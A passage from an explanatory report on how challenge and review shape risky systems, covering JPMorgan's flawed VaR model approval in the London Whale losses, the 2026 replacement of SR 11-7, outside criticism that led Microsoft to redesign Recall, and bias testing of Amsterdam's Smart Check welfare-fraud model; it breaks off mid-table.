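A task force of JPMorgan managers reported on the losses in January 2013. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, a committee of the board did its own review and agreed with the substance of the report. JPMorgan also cautioned in the filing that regulators might see the facts differently. In March 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report of about 300 pages, in which it was more critical of the bank and also faulted the OCC.

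The office began work on a new VaR model for the portfolio in 2011. It had legitimate reasons, since the old model handled some of the derivatives poorly and new international capital rules were coming. Some staff also wanted a new model because they thought the old one made the portfolio look too risky. The modeller reported to the trading side of the office, whose limits depended on the model's results. The task force found that the modeller had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than the office provided. These poor incentives and the lack of expertise made the independent review more important.

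The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the office, carried out that review. The group considered an alternative, a VaR model that JPMorgan's investment bank already used, and agreed with the office that the new model suited this portfolio better. But it back-tested the new model on only some of the trading days in a two-month period. The modeller told the group that the office lacked the data for more, and neither the group nor the office's own risk managers objected. SR 11-7 allowed for missing data, but only if the bank added other controls. The review failed mainly because the reviewers lacked the competence to recognise how little such a short test could establish.

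In mid-January 2012, the office's reported VaR exceeded its own limit and helped push the whole bank over a limit of $125 million. Executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million in anticipation of the new model, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from the bank's investigation. The breaches gave the office a reason to hurry, and its staff pressed the Model Review Group to finish its review. The task force found some evidence that the group sped up its work as a result and may have been more willing to overlook problems.

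After executives had raised a limit expecting a model to pass review, reviewers who rejected the model would have had to explain to them why the bank was still taking too much risk. The review group was formally independent, but this pressure weakened its incentive to look for faults and its influence over the launch date.

The group did find the most important practical weakness, which was that staff calculated VaR by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. It called this process "error prone" but approved the model at the end of January on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation. According to the task force, the group had no good reason to think that the office could do this in time, and nobody checked whether it had. The office never automated the process, and its staff kept changing formulas and code with few controls.

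This is the clearest example in the case of reviewers failing to influence a launch. They identified the problem and wrote a suitable remedy into the approval, but let the launch go ahead before it was in place. Under SR 11-7, the bank could have kept the old model as the official measure until automation was complete, or run both models and checked the higher figure against the trading limit.

### The spreadsheet error and the loss

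The Senate subcommittee found that the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million when the new model took effect, although the trades were no safer than before. The lower figure brought the office within its limit and gave it room to take on more risk.

Part of the fall came from a spreadsheet error. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the spreadsheet halved every movement. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet gave 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105).

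The task force concluded that the error probably halved the volatility in the calculation and lowered VaR. Reported VaR also fell by half, but the error may not have caused the whole fall, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways and the task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. If it entered after the approval, no review of the original formulas could have caught it, although automation and controls on changes might have. Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous account of the case, mentions a dispute over whether the error was deliberate, but the task force treated it as a mistake.

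Forensic Legibility also makes a good criticism of the approval. The reviewers asked whether the new method was defensible, but gave too little weight to the fact that the people proposing it would look less risky if it passed. A reviewer who took this seriously would have investigated the halving before accepting it, perhaps by running both models on the same trades and explaining each difference.

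The OCC had a chance to ask the same question. It supervised the bank from outside and had examiners stationed there, an arrangement that some people have since compared to evaluators working inside AI companies. The Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan's routine reports to the OCC disclosed both the breached limits and the new model that halved VaR, but the OCC did not investigate at the time, so its examiners' independence and legal authority did not help.

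According to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio's net size tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. Managers halted the trading in late March, but the bank could not quickly exit such large positions. On 10 May it announced a loss of $2 billion, which eventually reached about $6.2 billion. The bank also went back to the old model, which raised its figure for the office's average VaR in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

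### How much of the loss the model explains

Days after the announcement, *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported that experts disagreed about VaR's role, with some regarding it as an "innocent bystander" and others as a "willing accomplice". Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) noted that the bank's report put part of the blame on the spreadsheet error, but nobody has produced a credible figure for how large that part was.

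Traders chose the positions that lost money and made them larger as losses mounted, and their managers let them. The model contributed by removing a warning. The portfolio had reported losses of only about $100 million by the end of January, so nearly all of the $6.2 billion came after the new model took effect. This timing is consistent with a large role for the model, but it doesn't show that the traders would have stopped without it.

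There are good reasons to think that the office might have disputed or dismissed even an accurate VaR figure. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012, most of them involving measures other than VaR. The office responded to many of these by disputing the measure or raising the limit. When another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the eventual loss, a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage".

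However, VaR had more influence than the other measures because it counted towards a limit for the whole bank. When the office breached that limit in January, the matter went to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Under the old model, the office would probably have had to ask for a higher limit repeatedly as the portfolio grew, and each request would have given someone outside the office a chance to refuse. The new model arguably removed one of the stronger checks on a failing strategy. A better review might have limited the loss but would not necessarily have prevented it.

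The task force's findings support this view. The task force listed the inadequate approval of the model as one of five main failings, along with poor judgement by the office, weak oversight, an understaffed risk team and limits that were not detailed enough. Its members were managers of the bank and so had an interest in spreading the blame, but the Senate's evidence on the ignored limits supports this view too.

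The remedies were mostly about people and authority. JPMorgan Chase replaced the managers responsible, reclaimed pay from those most directly involved and halved Dimon's annual pay to $11.5 million. The board asked for regular reports on model approvals and stated its expectations for the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff, which closely match the regulators' criteria of competence, influence and incentives. It also required a board committee's approval before the bank hired or fired its chief risk officer, which gives that officer some protection when refusing a request from the business.

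### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but describes its conditions as expertise, independence and "organizational standing and influence". This list is close to the old one, but independence replaces incentives, and the new guidance drops the advice about reviewers' pay.

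| Question | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What makes challenge effective? | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| How should a bank judge a validation? | By its actions and results, with separate reporting lines as a possible support | By its rigour and effectiveness rather than the organisation chart |
| Can a bank use a model before validating it? | Yes, if a lack of data or similar limits prevent validation, with other controls | Yes, in circumstances such as "an urgent business need", with suitable controls |
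| How often should a bank review a model? | At least once a year | It depends on the model |
| What about spreadsheets? | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in spreadsheets is not a model |
| Does it cover generative AI? | Written before such systems were in use | No, and it also excludes agentic AI |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. In 2011, regulators had already written that independence was "not an end in itself" and had allowed some use of models before validation. The new wording on rigour also fits the JPMorgan case, in which the review group was organisationally separate but still approved the model.

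The exception for urgent business needs is more worrying. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office could have argued that its breached limit created an urgent need. SR 26-2 would still call for controls, such as restrictions on use or closer monitoring, but these are hard to apply when the unvalidated model is itself the control. If a bank wants to relax a trading limit based on a new model, it should at least keep using the old measure until the review is finished.

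The spreadsheet exclusion would probably not have exempted JPMorgan's model, which was complex and applied statistical theory. But the model's most costly known error was in a single division, and validators who take the exclusion to mean that arithmetic is unimportant could miss a similar error.

Banks also face less pressure to comply. The agencies state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they note in a footnote that they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

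SR 26-2 continues to apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies said they excluded these because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and that a bank's general risk management should determine what controls to apply to them.

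### Arguments about flexibility

The agencies want banks to match the effort they put into a model to the risk it poses. The OCC argues in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, that a practice effective at one bank may be ineffective at another. In 2025, it had already told small community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year. A bank with limited staff may do more good by examining its lending model thoroughly than by filling in an annual form for every minor forecast.

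A further argument is that the old methods fit generative AI badly. Validators can compare a VaR estimate with the next day's loss, but a chatbot's advice to a customer may have no single correct answer to compare it with. A vendor may also update the underlying model or decline to explain how it works. American Banker's article accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects, and reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change. Stanley (2026) notes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is moving so fast, but maintains that banks must still face the risks.

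The same American Banker article criticizes the regulators for removing the old framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, it argues, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. With AI agents, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread through a business process with no one person responsible for it. The article cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures are self-reported and cover companies in general, but they suggest that many will not develop a replacement framework on their own.

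Removing the threat of criticism from examiners may also weaken reviewers inside banks. A validator who wanted to delay a launch could once warn that examiners would object. Now the validator has to persuade managers that the model is unsafe, which is harder when they want to launch and the evidence is incomplete. Supporters of the change could reply that reviewers should be arguing about safety anyway, and that fear of examiners often produced paperwork instead of better models. The published evidence does not show which effect is larger.

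Some politicians want stricter supervision. *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* (Law360) reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing growing risks from AI, had asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September 2026 state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

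By June 2026 examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that they can use existing tools without new rules. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone further. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described regulators stepping up their efforts to contain the risks.

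Banks therefore have to answer questions about generative and agentic AI without federal model guidance on what a good answer would be. When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, almost eight months later.

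## How outside criticism changed Microsoft Recall

The security researchers who criticised Microsoft Recall in 2024 had no official role, unlike JPMorgan's model reviewers and the OCC's examiners, who were officially responsible for questioning the bank's model. Recall is a Windows feature that takes screenshots and lets the user search them later. Microsoft announced it about four weeks before the planned launch. Within that time, critics analysed an early version and Microsoft postponed the launch. The company later rebuilt much of the design.

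### The design in May 2024

Recall came with Copilot+ PCs, a new class of laptop with a chip for running AI models without an internet connection. People often remember seeing something on a computer without remembering where, and Microsoft wanted to help them find it.

Every few seconds, Recall saves a screenshot, which Microsoft calls a snapshot, and adds any text in it to a database. AI models on the laptop also turn text and images into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Text and images with similar meanings get similar vectors, so people can find a snapshot by describing it in words that never appeared on the screen.

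Nadella and Mehdi (2024, *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*) presented Recall at a launch event on 20 May. A colleague searched for a blue pantsuit for her grandmother, and Recall found the family's conversation about it on the chat service Discord. Mehdi said Microsoft was taking a "very conservative approach". He said Recall's records would stay on the laptop, Microsoft would not train AI models on them, and users could delete anything. Microsoft's written announcement, also titled *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*, added that users could pause Recall or exclude particular apps and websites.

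Microsoft planned to release Recall as a preview on 18 June. It announced changes to that plan in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) and described the new design in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Microsoft announced the general release in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), although it still labelled Recall a preview.

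| Date | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Announced Recall for 18 June |
| 7 June 2024 | Promised three changes and kept the date |
| 13 June 2024 | Dropped the date and said volunteer testers, called Windows Insiders, would get Recall first |
| 27 September 2024 | Published the full redesign |
| 25 April 2025 | Began a gradual general release, with the European Economic Area to follow later in the year |

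### What researchers found in early versions

In *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont described getting Recall to run on a computer without the new AI chip and examining it for about a week. Recall was saving the text of nearly everything on the screen in a database that other programs could read. An Ars Technica article, carried by Packet Storm as *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasnt Earned*, reported that Ars journalists had tested an early version and confirmed how easily someone with access to the PC could find and view the data. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the records.

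These findings undermined three assumptions that the design depended on. One was that software running under a user's account acts for the user. Any program a person starts on Windows can generally read that person's files, including a malicious program started by mistake. Criminals already steal saved passwords this way, using programs called "infostealers". Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because Windows decrypts files for whoever is logged in.

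Beaumont ran a common infostealer on a machine with Microsoft's security software. The software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to respond, by which time the infostealer had taken the Recall data. The database was small enough to steal quickly, at about 90 kilobytes for several days of work. If "several" means four, three months of someone's screen text would take up about two megabytes, less than many phone photos.

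Microsoft had also assumed that storing data locally made it safe. It told Fortune (2024) that Recall data was "not accessed by Microsoft or anyone who does not have device access". Keeping the data on the laptop protects it from a break-in at Microsoft's data centres, but malware can give a remote attacker access to the device, and a violent partner may have physical access to it. Beaumont reported that privacy specialists were extremely worried about domestic abuse, and said he could open the database from a different account on the same computer. In *1st June 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that malware could now target a single file containing huge amounts of valuable information.

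Microsoft's remaining assumption was that people would accept having Recall on by default. The company called it optional, but it was on unless the buyer clicked through options during setup to turn it off. There is a reasonable argument for this default, since Recall can't find what it never recorded, and people may realise they want it only after they have lost something. But it meant recording people who did not understand what they had agreed to. Beaumont thought Microsoft's leaders had imagined a busy manager looking for last month's documents, when most Windows users are people at home who make mistakes they may not want to remember.

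Some observers thought the critics were overreacting. *Microsoft, Please Address the Recall Concerns Immediately* argued that claims about how easily Recall could be hacked ranged from scare tactics to misinformation. It also said Microsoft should have predicted the criticism and published thorough documentation to prove its own claims. Malware on a PC could already do serious damage, but Recall would have given it passwords and months of private conversations and documents, already sorted and searchable.

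### The redesign, objection by objection

On 7 June, six days after Willison linked to Beaumont's post, Microsoft promised a new default, a sign-in requirement and stronger encryption. It still planned to ship Recall on 18 June. Microsoft later abandoned that date, and its September description of Recall added isolated processing, a filter for sensitive content and a way to remove the feature.

Microsoft addressed the objection about consent by turning Recall off by default. Users now choose during setup whether to save snapshots. An employer's IT department can disable snapshots but can't enable them for an employee. The new default was probably the most valuable change, because it protects people who have never heard of Recall and would not have looked for the setting.

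Critics had also objected that anyone using an unlocked laptop could browse its owner's past activity. Users must now enrol in Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in by face or fingerprint, and sign in again to view or search their snapshots. Microsoft accepts a PIN as a fallback once Recall is running, so that a broken sensor doesn't lock people out of their data. A partner who knows the PIN may still be able to view the snapshots, so this only partly resolves the objection about domestic abuse.

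Microsoft dealt with the readable database by encrypting the snapshots and the search index. Each snapshot has its own key, and a security chip in the laptop helps protect the keys, which are tied to the user's identity. A thief who copies the files, or someone who logs in to another account, cannot read the data.

Encryption alone would not stop malware from reading snapshots while Recall had them open. Microsoft therefore moved the decryption and searching into an *enclave*, a part of memory that the rest of Windows can't read, even with administrator rights. When the user signs in and searches, the enclave releases only the results. Access expires after a time, and Recall limits the rate of requests. Microsoft wrote that the expiry "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with the user's sign-in. But the program that displays the results has to run outside the enclave,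 and Microsoft classed it as "untrusted".

The original version of Recall had no filter for sensitive information. On Mastodon, Beaumont quoted Microsoft's own warning that Recall would "not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers". The redesign added a filter, on by default, that looks for passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. Tom's Hardware tested it in December 2024, after Recall had reached Windows Insiders. Slashdot's *Microsoft Recall Screenshots Credit Cards, Social Security Numbers* quotes the finding that the filter worked on two shopping sites but missed a card number in a Notepad window, even with "Capital One Visa" written beside it. A better filter might catch that number, but a diagnosis or a confession would be much harder to recognise because it has no standard format.

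People who distrusted Recall also wanted to remove it. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft outlines Recall security*, Microsoft had recently confirmed that users could not uninstall it. In September the company said users could remove it entirely through Windows settings. It later added that Windows might temporarily keep copies of some non-executable files.

### The reviews Microsoft commissioned

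In September, Microsoft described three assessments of Recall. Its Offensive Research & Security Engineering team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, had spent months on design reviews and penetration tests. An outside security vendor had done an independent design review and penetration test. Microsoft had also completed a responsible AI impact assessment that covered harms and ways to reduce them.

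These are the right kinds of review, but Microsoft published no findings from any of them. It did not name the vendor, describe what the vendor was allowed to examine, or list any change that resulted. An outsider can compare the new design with Beaumont's objections but not with those of Microsoft's paid reviewers. A short summary of each objection and the response would have revealed little to attackers, since the company had already described the architecture in detail.

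Microsoft also did not say when the reviews took place. If they began before May, the reviewers either missed the readable database or could not get it changed. If they began later, Microsoft had been about to release the product without them. Microsoft had presumably approved the first design internally, because Mehdi told the launch audience that Recall followed the company's responsible AI principles and standards.

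Microsoft may have launched Recall with these problems because its staff treated malware on the PC as a separate issue. That is more plausible than a lack of skill, since one outsider found the main problems in about a week. Even in its June post, the company still said that the best way to protect information on a PC was to secure the whole PC. A reviewer who accepted that premise could have checked Recall carefully and approved it. Someone may also have objected and been overruled. Beaumont called on Microsoft to review the decision-making behind the launch, but the company did not mention such a review when it announced the redesign.

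### Other people's messages

Making Recall opt-in does not protect the people who write to its users. Beaumont found that Recall kept messages after the user had deleted them and captured messages set to disappear automatically. If one person in a group chat uses Recall, it can save what everyone else writes. The problem was visible in the launch demonstration, when Recall retrieved a family's Discord chat.

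Microsoft responds that users can exclude apps, delete snapshots and limit how long Recall keeps them. It reported that some people in its early internal tests had excluded communication apps. However, only the person making the recording has these controls. Recipients could already take screenshots of private messages, but Recall does it automatically, so a recipient may save a message without deciding to.

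Other software makers responded by blocking Recall in their apps. *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (Schneier, 2025) drew attention to the block in Signal, a messaging app known for its privacy. The student columnist Huxley Westemeier reported that the web browser Brave blocks Recall too. A block in an app can protect everyone who uses that app on Windows, while a setting in Recall protects only one laptop. But each software maker then has to protect its own users from a feature of the operating system, and the block doesn't cover messages pasted into another program.

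Excluding websites also works imperfectly. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* warns that parts of an excluded site can still appear in snapshots, for example when a news article includes a post from it. On its privacy page, Microsoft says only that the filter for passwords and card numbers "helps reduce" the number that Recall stores.

### The dispute of 2026

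Hagenah returned to Recall after the general release. The iTnews article *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* describes the attack he reported privately to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. He found no fault with the encryption and called the enclave "rock solid". The weakness was in the program that displays the timeline. That program receives decrypted snapshots and has too little protection against other software running under the same account.

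Hagenah's new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, waits until the user opens Recall and signs in, then collects the data the enclave releases. Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*, quoting Ars Technica, reported that the tool can keep collecting data after the user closes Recall, including older records as well as new ones. It can also retrieve the latest screenshot or delete the whole database without a sign-in. Beaumont confirmed the problem, according to a summary on daily.dev.

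Microsoft closed the case on 3 April after concluding that the behaviour fell within Recall's documented security design. A spokesperson thanked Hagenah but said the methods "do not represent a bypass of a security boundary", and pointed to the time limit and the restrictions on repeated requests. *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sided with Microsoft, arguing that Recall protects data as the company has always claimed and that any app a user runs after signing in might reach that data.

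This is a fair description of how Windows usually works, and Microsoft had disclosed in 2024 that the display program was outside the enclave. But it had also presented the time limit as a defence against malware that takes advantage of a user's sign-in, which is what Hagenah's tool does. Microsoft's statement was not necessarily false, because "restricts" is weaker than "prevents", but many readers would have expected more protection than Hagenah found.

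The redesign nevertheless made the attack considerably harder. In the 2024 preview, malware could copy months of text at any time from any PC with the default settings. In 2026, it could get the full history only from the PC of someone who had chosen to use Recall, and it had to wait for that person to sign in. The design still relied on the assumption that software under a user's account acts for the user, but this mattered in fewer situations.

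### What public challenge achieved and what it cost

The timing and content of the changes strongly suggest that outside criticism caused many of them. On 7 June, before any customer had Recall, Microsoft acknowledged that it had heard a "clear signal", and most of the redesign corresponds to weaknesses that critics had described in public. Pressure also came from regulators. BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* reported that the UK's data protection regulator was making enquiries, and Fortune reported that Ireland's had asked for information. Microsoft attributed the delay to its commitment to security and its wish for more feedback. But the researchers showed what was wrong in enough detail for engineers to fix it, and gave journalists claims they could verify.

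Microsoft had been ready to ship Recall on by default, with a readable database, whatever its internal reviewers had said before May. Beaumont and Hagenah had no vote on the launch and could not see the plans, but publicity gave them temporary influence because Microsoft needed people to buy the new laptops and could still change Recall before customers depended on it.

The criticism came after the announcement, when manufacturers had already opened orders for Copilot+ PCs. Engineers had to redesign the storage and how programs accessed it, which would have been easier before executives had promised a launch. Recall's general release came more than ten months after the original date. Microsoft also lost some trust that better security could not easily restore. If it had given a few outside researchers the same software in confidence a few months earlier, they could probably have found the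 main faults in time for the company to fix them quietly.

The dispute also created problems for the critics and the public. Researchers had to work on unsupported machines, and some of the argument was about exaggerated claims. Beaumont held back technical details to give Microsoft time to act, while Hagenah published a working tool. Releasing it before launch endangered few people because almost nobody had any Recall data to steal. By 2026 Recall had real users, so publishing a new tool was riskier.

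The two episodes also suggest that this kind of standing doesn't last. In 2026 Hagenah reported a new flaw through Microsoft's official process and provided source code, but the company decided it had nothing to fix. The new flaw was narrower than the old ones, which may explain much of the difference in Microsoft's response. But Microsoft also no longer had a launch to protect, and a critic without formal authority had few other ways to insist on a change.

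The redesign kept continuous screen recording as the basis of Recall. In October 2026, Huculak reported in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that Microsoft was testing an app in which people choose what to save and search for it later, with no automatic recording. This would be less useful for finding something that nobody thought to save, but it would give an infostealer much less to take, and a friend's disappearing message would stay on the computer only if someone decided to keep it.

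## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

When the city of Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, it asked for criticism well before launch, including from people on welfare. Microsoft, by contrast, heard from outside critics only after it had announced Recall. Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and abandoned it later that year.

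Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center carries their joint article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the technical results. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals but saw no sign of tampering.

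### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigated, and avoid bias. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess, and that the city's stated aim was to keep people out of that debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million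 a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Officials had good reason to worry about bias. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most of those accused were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised someone's score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

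The city's public entry for the model, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, describes the planned safeguards against the model's errors. One enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and someone in a different department would make the decision. Caseworkers could still refer applications that the model had not flagged. If the initial check worked well, some people the model wrongly flagged would not face a full investigation.

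### Who reviewed the plan

The city carried out several impact assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights, and consulted people inside and outside the government. The Pulitzer Center reports the verdicts of the official and paid reviewers, but not the questions the city asked them.

| Reviewer | Role | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | The city's internal check on its use of personal data | Approved |
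| Amsterdam Personal Data Commission | Public body consulted on the model | Approved |
| Deloitte | Consulting firm with a €35,000 contract | Approved |
| Civic AI Lab, University of Amsterdam | Academic group consulted on the project | Its director, Sennay Ghebreab, says that models built on historical data reproduce historic biases |
| Participation Council | 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, asked for feedback on the plan | Obtained changes, then told the city to stop |
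| Hans de Zwart | Digital rights advocate who informally reviewed the city's AI systems | Called the problems "fundamental" and "unfixable" |

The reviewers who objected were the ones who asked whether the city should use the system. A data protection officer can properly approve a system as lawful without deciding that question.

Elected politicians were even less involved. Members of the city council, which is separate from the Participation Council, learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

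### Objections to the model and to the idea

City employees presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Some of the council's objections were about how the model worked. In response, the city reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age.

The council also objected to having the model at all. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate. The city continued the experiment, and the council stopped taking part.

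De Zwart saw the plan in February 2023 and warned that correcting the model's treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postal codes. He said such biases would be hard to detect. He also objected more broadly to judging people by data about past behaviour when nobody can predict what they will do.

Engineers can resolve an objection to a variable by removing it, but they cannot resolve an objection to scoring applicants at all, because whether the city should do so is a political question. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, and he attributed the resistance to emotion and fear of another scandal. His explanation does not address the argument about proportionality, which rested mostly on arithmetic.

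The council countered by proposing to leave the model out. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that would instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Its mistakes might lead to unnecessary letters rather than the visits from investigators that Smart Check's mistakes could cause. The algorithm would still need data on people who had not asked the city for anything, which also raises privacy problems.

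### Measuring bias in the first version

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results showed bias against migrants and men, but the amount of bias and the groups affected depended on how the city measured it.

Based on rates from Lighthouse Reports, the model would flag 346 of every 1,000 applicants with Dutch nationality, including 137 who did not need investigating. It would flag 530 of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch nationality, including 177 who did not need investigating. The rates also imply that, in total, 530 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating.

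| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 346/1,000 = 35% | 530/1,000 = 53% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that are wrong | 137/346 = 40% | 177/530 = 33% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 137/1,000 = 14% | 177/1,000 = 18% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who are flagged anyway | 137/530 = 26% | 177/403 = 44% |

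The model was less fair to non-Dutch applicants on every measure in the table except the false discovery rate, on which it was less fair to Dutch applicants. Someone who wanted to defend or attack the model could choose a measure that supported their case.

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. This fits the advice in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which distinguishes assistive systems, where people are harmed if the system misses them, from punitive ones, where they are harmed if it selects them. By choosing this measure, the city in effect treated Smart Check as punitive, although officials said its purpose was to protect people from debt.

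On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged (177 compared with 137). Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

All these measures depend on the *labels*, the city's records of which applications deserved investigation. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. If staff were too quick to find fault with migrants, some wrongful flags would count as correct, and the model would look fairer to migrants than it was.

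### The correction and its side effects

The team corrected the bias by *reweighting*, which means making some past cases count more than others in training. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data had been labelled as deserving investigation, the team would count each of those 40 as 1.25 people and each of those 60 as 0.83, which makes both totals about 50. It would then count the remaining Western applicants for less and the remaining non-Western applicants for more, so that the model no longer learns to associate nationality with a need for investigation.

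On the test data, the correction nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. However, the city did not try to correct other biases, and the correction had side effects.

Reweighting affected other measures of fairness. If the city cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 and kept all 353 correct ones, the false discovery rate for that group (the share of flags that are wrong) would fall from 33% to 28%, while the rate for Dutch applicants would stay at 40%. Reweighting changes the correct flags too, so the real figures would differ, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups did grow substantially.

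Lighthouse calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The number of wrongful flags in a group can be calculated in two ways:

*share flagged × false discovery rate = false positive rate × share who don't deserve investigation*

If the last term differs between groups, the other three can all be equal only if the model never wrongly flags anyone. So the city could not satisfy every definition of fairness, but a more accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at once.

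The correction also made the model less fair to full-time parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city missed this because it had not checked whether applicants had children. The result supports the general warning that fixing unfairness to one group can hide or worsen unfairness to another, although it is not the exact problem de Zwart described.

The team was still encouraged. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated almost all the groups the city had checked more equally.

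### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The city's entry gives its dates as April to July, while Lighthouse gives June to August.

Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had. It was no better than they were at picking out applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned, mostly in the opposite direction.

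| Screening | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by gender |
|---|---|---|
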